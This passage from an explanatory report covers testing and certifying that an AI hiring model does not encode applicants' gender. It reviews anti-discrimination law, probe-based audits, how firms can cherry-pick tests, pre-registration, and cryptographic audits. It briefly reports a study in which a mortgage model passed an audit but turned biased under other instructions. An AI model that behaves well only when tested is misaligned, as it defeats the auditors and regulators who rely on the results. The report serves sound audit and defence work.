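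None of these steps depends on what the model represents. If the protected attribute were absent, interview rates would be equal, which would help the firm at the first step, but the firm could also show equal rates directly. Research on erasure could even help the applicant. If the firm's own tests show that an edited model halves the gap in interview rates and loses almost no accuracy, but the firm deploys the unedited one, the applicant could point to the edited model as the alternative.

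Title VII also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. LEACE applies the same formula to everyone and does not require a new applicant's sex as an input. An eraser that did require it for each applicant would come closer to what the law forbids.

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened since 2025. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give this enforcement low priority, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. In May 2025, a federal court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to proceed as a group in the case against Workday, with a disparate-impact claim under the separate age discrimination law.

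The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other attributes. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the act. A lender would have to check which version of the rules applied on the date of each decision.

State and city rules also focus on outcomes and testing. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit in the past year and to publish a summary. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have treated anti-bias testing, including its quality, scope and recency, as relevant evidence, so an old or narrow certificate would count for less. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI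 that has a discriminatory effect and from using postal codes as a proxy for protected groups.

The EU's AI Act classes most recruitment and credit-scoring systems as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duty now starts on 2 August 2028. A private firm's system that is already in use when the duty starts is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

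### Checking a model before release

The firm can accept weaker evidence for a check that only its own staff rely on. It only needs to show that a fixed set of probes cannot predict the attribute, because the result only decides whether engineers investigate further. If the same probes score 52% on one version and 58% on the next, something has changed, even though the first score did not prove the attribute was absent. A mistake is also easier to correct here than after a release of embeddings, because the firm can withdraw the model.

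Such a check should also cover the model's decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend combining audits of a model's outputs with steering experiments, because the mortgage model in their study passed an ordinary audit but became heavily biased under different instructions. They also made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer, so the firm should repeat its tests even after small updates.

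### Testing requires collecting the attribute

To test whether a model reveals applicants' ethnicity, the firm needs to know the ethnicity of many applicants. If it deletes this information because that seems safest, it can't train a probe or compare interview rates between ethnic groups.

The AI Act now allows more organisations to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 10(5) allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. The permission already applies, but the duty to test high-risk systems has not yet started. Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to test.

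The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
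- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions make a certificate harder to check. The ban on access by other parties hinders independent testers, who need labelled examples to train their probes. They could send their code to the firm and receive only the scores, but the firm's lawyers would have to decide whether this satisfies the condition. The duty to delete may leave the firm without labels when it needs to retest an updated model.

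Gender labels do not have to meet these conditions because gender is outside Article 9, but the firm still needs an ordinary legal basis for collecting them.

Collecting enough labels can take a long time. Suppose 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority and 40% of them agree to state their ethnicity. The firm would need about 50,000 applicants to obtain 1,000 labels for that group. The people who answer might also differ from those who do not.

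Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits American lenders from asking applicants about race, religion or sex, with exceptions that include mortgage monitoring and certain self-tests. A lender can instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors in those estimates can make leakage look smaller than it is.

The test also creates a new risk, because a probe that can predict ethnicity from a CV could be used to sort applicants by ethnicity. The firm therefore has to control access to the probe as well as the labels.

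### Choosing a test that the model will pass

A developer that chooses the layer, data and probe can often find a combination that its model will pass. Suppose the firm's model really leaks three points of gender information and the limit is two. With 2,400 test CVs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about one point, so the model would pass a single test about 16% of the time. If the firm tested ten separate samples and reported only the best result, the model would pass about 82% of the time.

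The firm could pass without relying on luck by testing a layer where gender is hard to read or by using a probe that is hard to train.

Fixing the test in advance removes much of this freedom. Before anyone sees the results, the firm would give an auditor a plan that names the model, layer, population, kinds of probe and pass mark. It would also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The firm would then publish the result of every planned test, including the failures.

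The firm's engineers have little reason to look hard for a leak, so the firm could pay outside specialists a fixed fee, plus a bonus for each leak they find. The specialists would choose their own probes and train them on one set of applicants. The auditor would keep a second set for a single final test, because specialists who could check their scores on it repeatedly would start to tune their probes to chance patterns in that set.

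Independence also depends on who appoints the auditor. New York City's rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier, but the employer can still choose and pay the auditor. The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office appoint outside auditors, though only for the systems it supervises.

A firm that builds on another company's model may not have access to the model's activations. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier and the developer specify the technical access that the developer needs to comply. A firm that plans to use probes should ask for that agreement to include access to activations.

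Finally, the firm has to retest whenever the model, the eraser, the prompt or the applicant pool changes. Further training can bring an erased attribute back, so the firm cannot assume that an old result holds for a new version.

### A cryptographic audit

Suppliers often refuse to show auditors their models, and auditors worry that a supplier will tailor its model to the test. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *AudiFair*, propose a way to audit a hidden model before anyone uses it. They combine three standard cryptographic tools:

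- A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The supplier fixes its model without revealing it and cannot change it later without detection.
- Coin tossing lets two parties generate random numbers that neither controls, which can prevent either from choosing convenient test data.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, such as that the committed model passed the test, without revealing anything else about the model.

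The method was tested on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many small trees. For a model with 100 trees and a dataset of 10,000 people with ten features each, the supplier needed 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor needed two seconds to check it. Each tree was at most three questions deep, so the model contained at most 700 yes-or-no questions. These timings do not show that the method would be practical for a language model, which has billions of weights.

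AudiFair checks whether a model's outputs are fair, so passing it would not show that gender is absent or unreadable inside the model. A firm could in principle use the same tools to prove that a particular probe had failed on committed activations. That would stop the firm from lying about the result, but another probe might still succeed. It would be better to prove how many women and men fall into each cell of a representation like FARE's, because limits based on those counts hold for every classifier. Either way, the auditor would need to trust the gender labels.

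### Two certificates for the CV-screening model

The firm might be tempted to publish a statement like this:

> Our recruitment AI does not represent gender. Independent experts tested it with advanced probes and found no gender information, so every candidate receives an unbiased decision.

No evidence described so far could support this statement. A probe's failure to find gender information does not prove that the model has none, and tests at one layer do not cover the whole model. Even if the model had no gender information, suitable women and men might not have the same chance of an interview. The statement also gives no model version, population or date, so nobody could check it or tell when it had stopped being true.

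The firm could defend the claim in the next certificate. All the certificate's details and figures are illustrative. Probe percentages are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 50%.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probes listed below predicted applicants' gender only slightly better than guessing from the code that our system uses to choose interviewees. |
| Model | CV Screener 3.1 and its eraser. The auditor holds a cryptographic fingerprint of both. |
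| Layer | The 64-number code that the eraser computes from the last token's vector at layer 28. The interview classifier receives nothing else. |
| Population | People who applied in English for jobs in the EU between July 2025 and June 2026. |
| Labels | Applicants' own answers, "woman" or "man". The test excludes the 22% who gave another answer or none. |
| Probes | Logistic regression, neural networks with one to five hidden layers, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Outside specialists trained them on 40,000 applicants. All four kinds detected a weak gender signal that the auditor had planted in a copy of the data. |
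| Overall result | The best probe scored 52.1% on 10,000 women and 10,000 men whom nobody had used for training. The upper 95% confidence bound is 53.1%, and the pass mark, fixed in advance, was 54%. |
| Subgroups | Engineering: 53.0%, upper bound 55.2%. Care work: 52.4%, upper bound 54.6%. Over 60: 52.8%, upper bound 57.1%. The pass mark was 56%, so we make no claim about applicants over 60. |
| Interview rates | The system invited 24.8% of the women and 25.6% of the men in the overall test. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.4 points in favour of women to 2.0 points in favour of men. |
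| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if we change the model, eraser, prompt or interview classifier, or start recruiting for different kinds of jobs. |
| Excluded claims | We do not claim that gender is absent, that other probes could not read it, that other layers do not contain it, or that the system does not use it. We do not claim that decisions are fair or lawful, or that the data is anonymous. We make no claim about non-binary applicants or about race, age or health. |

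The subgroup results come from separate samples of 4,000 engineering applicants, 4,000 care applicants and 1,000 applicants over 60, each half women and half men. The upper bounds are adjusted for the number of results, which is 16 because four kinds of probe were run on each of four groups. The over-60 sample is small, so its upper bound is more than four points above the measured score. The firm could not pass that group on its low measured leakage alone.

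These bounds allow for luck in the choice of test applicants but not for the possibility that someone trains a better probe. The certificate would therefore suit an internal release check, or a client that wants to know how thoroughly the firm tested its system, but it would not justify publishing the 64-number codes.

Few applicants will read a table like this, so the firm also needs a short version that doesn't claim the model does not represent gender. It could write, "Outside specialists tried to predict applicants' gender from the data our system uses to choose interviewees and did only slightly better than guessing. This does not prove that the system is free of bias."
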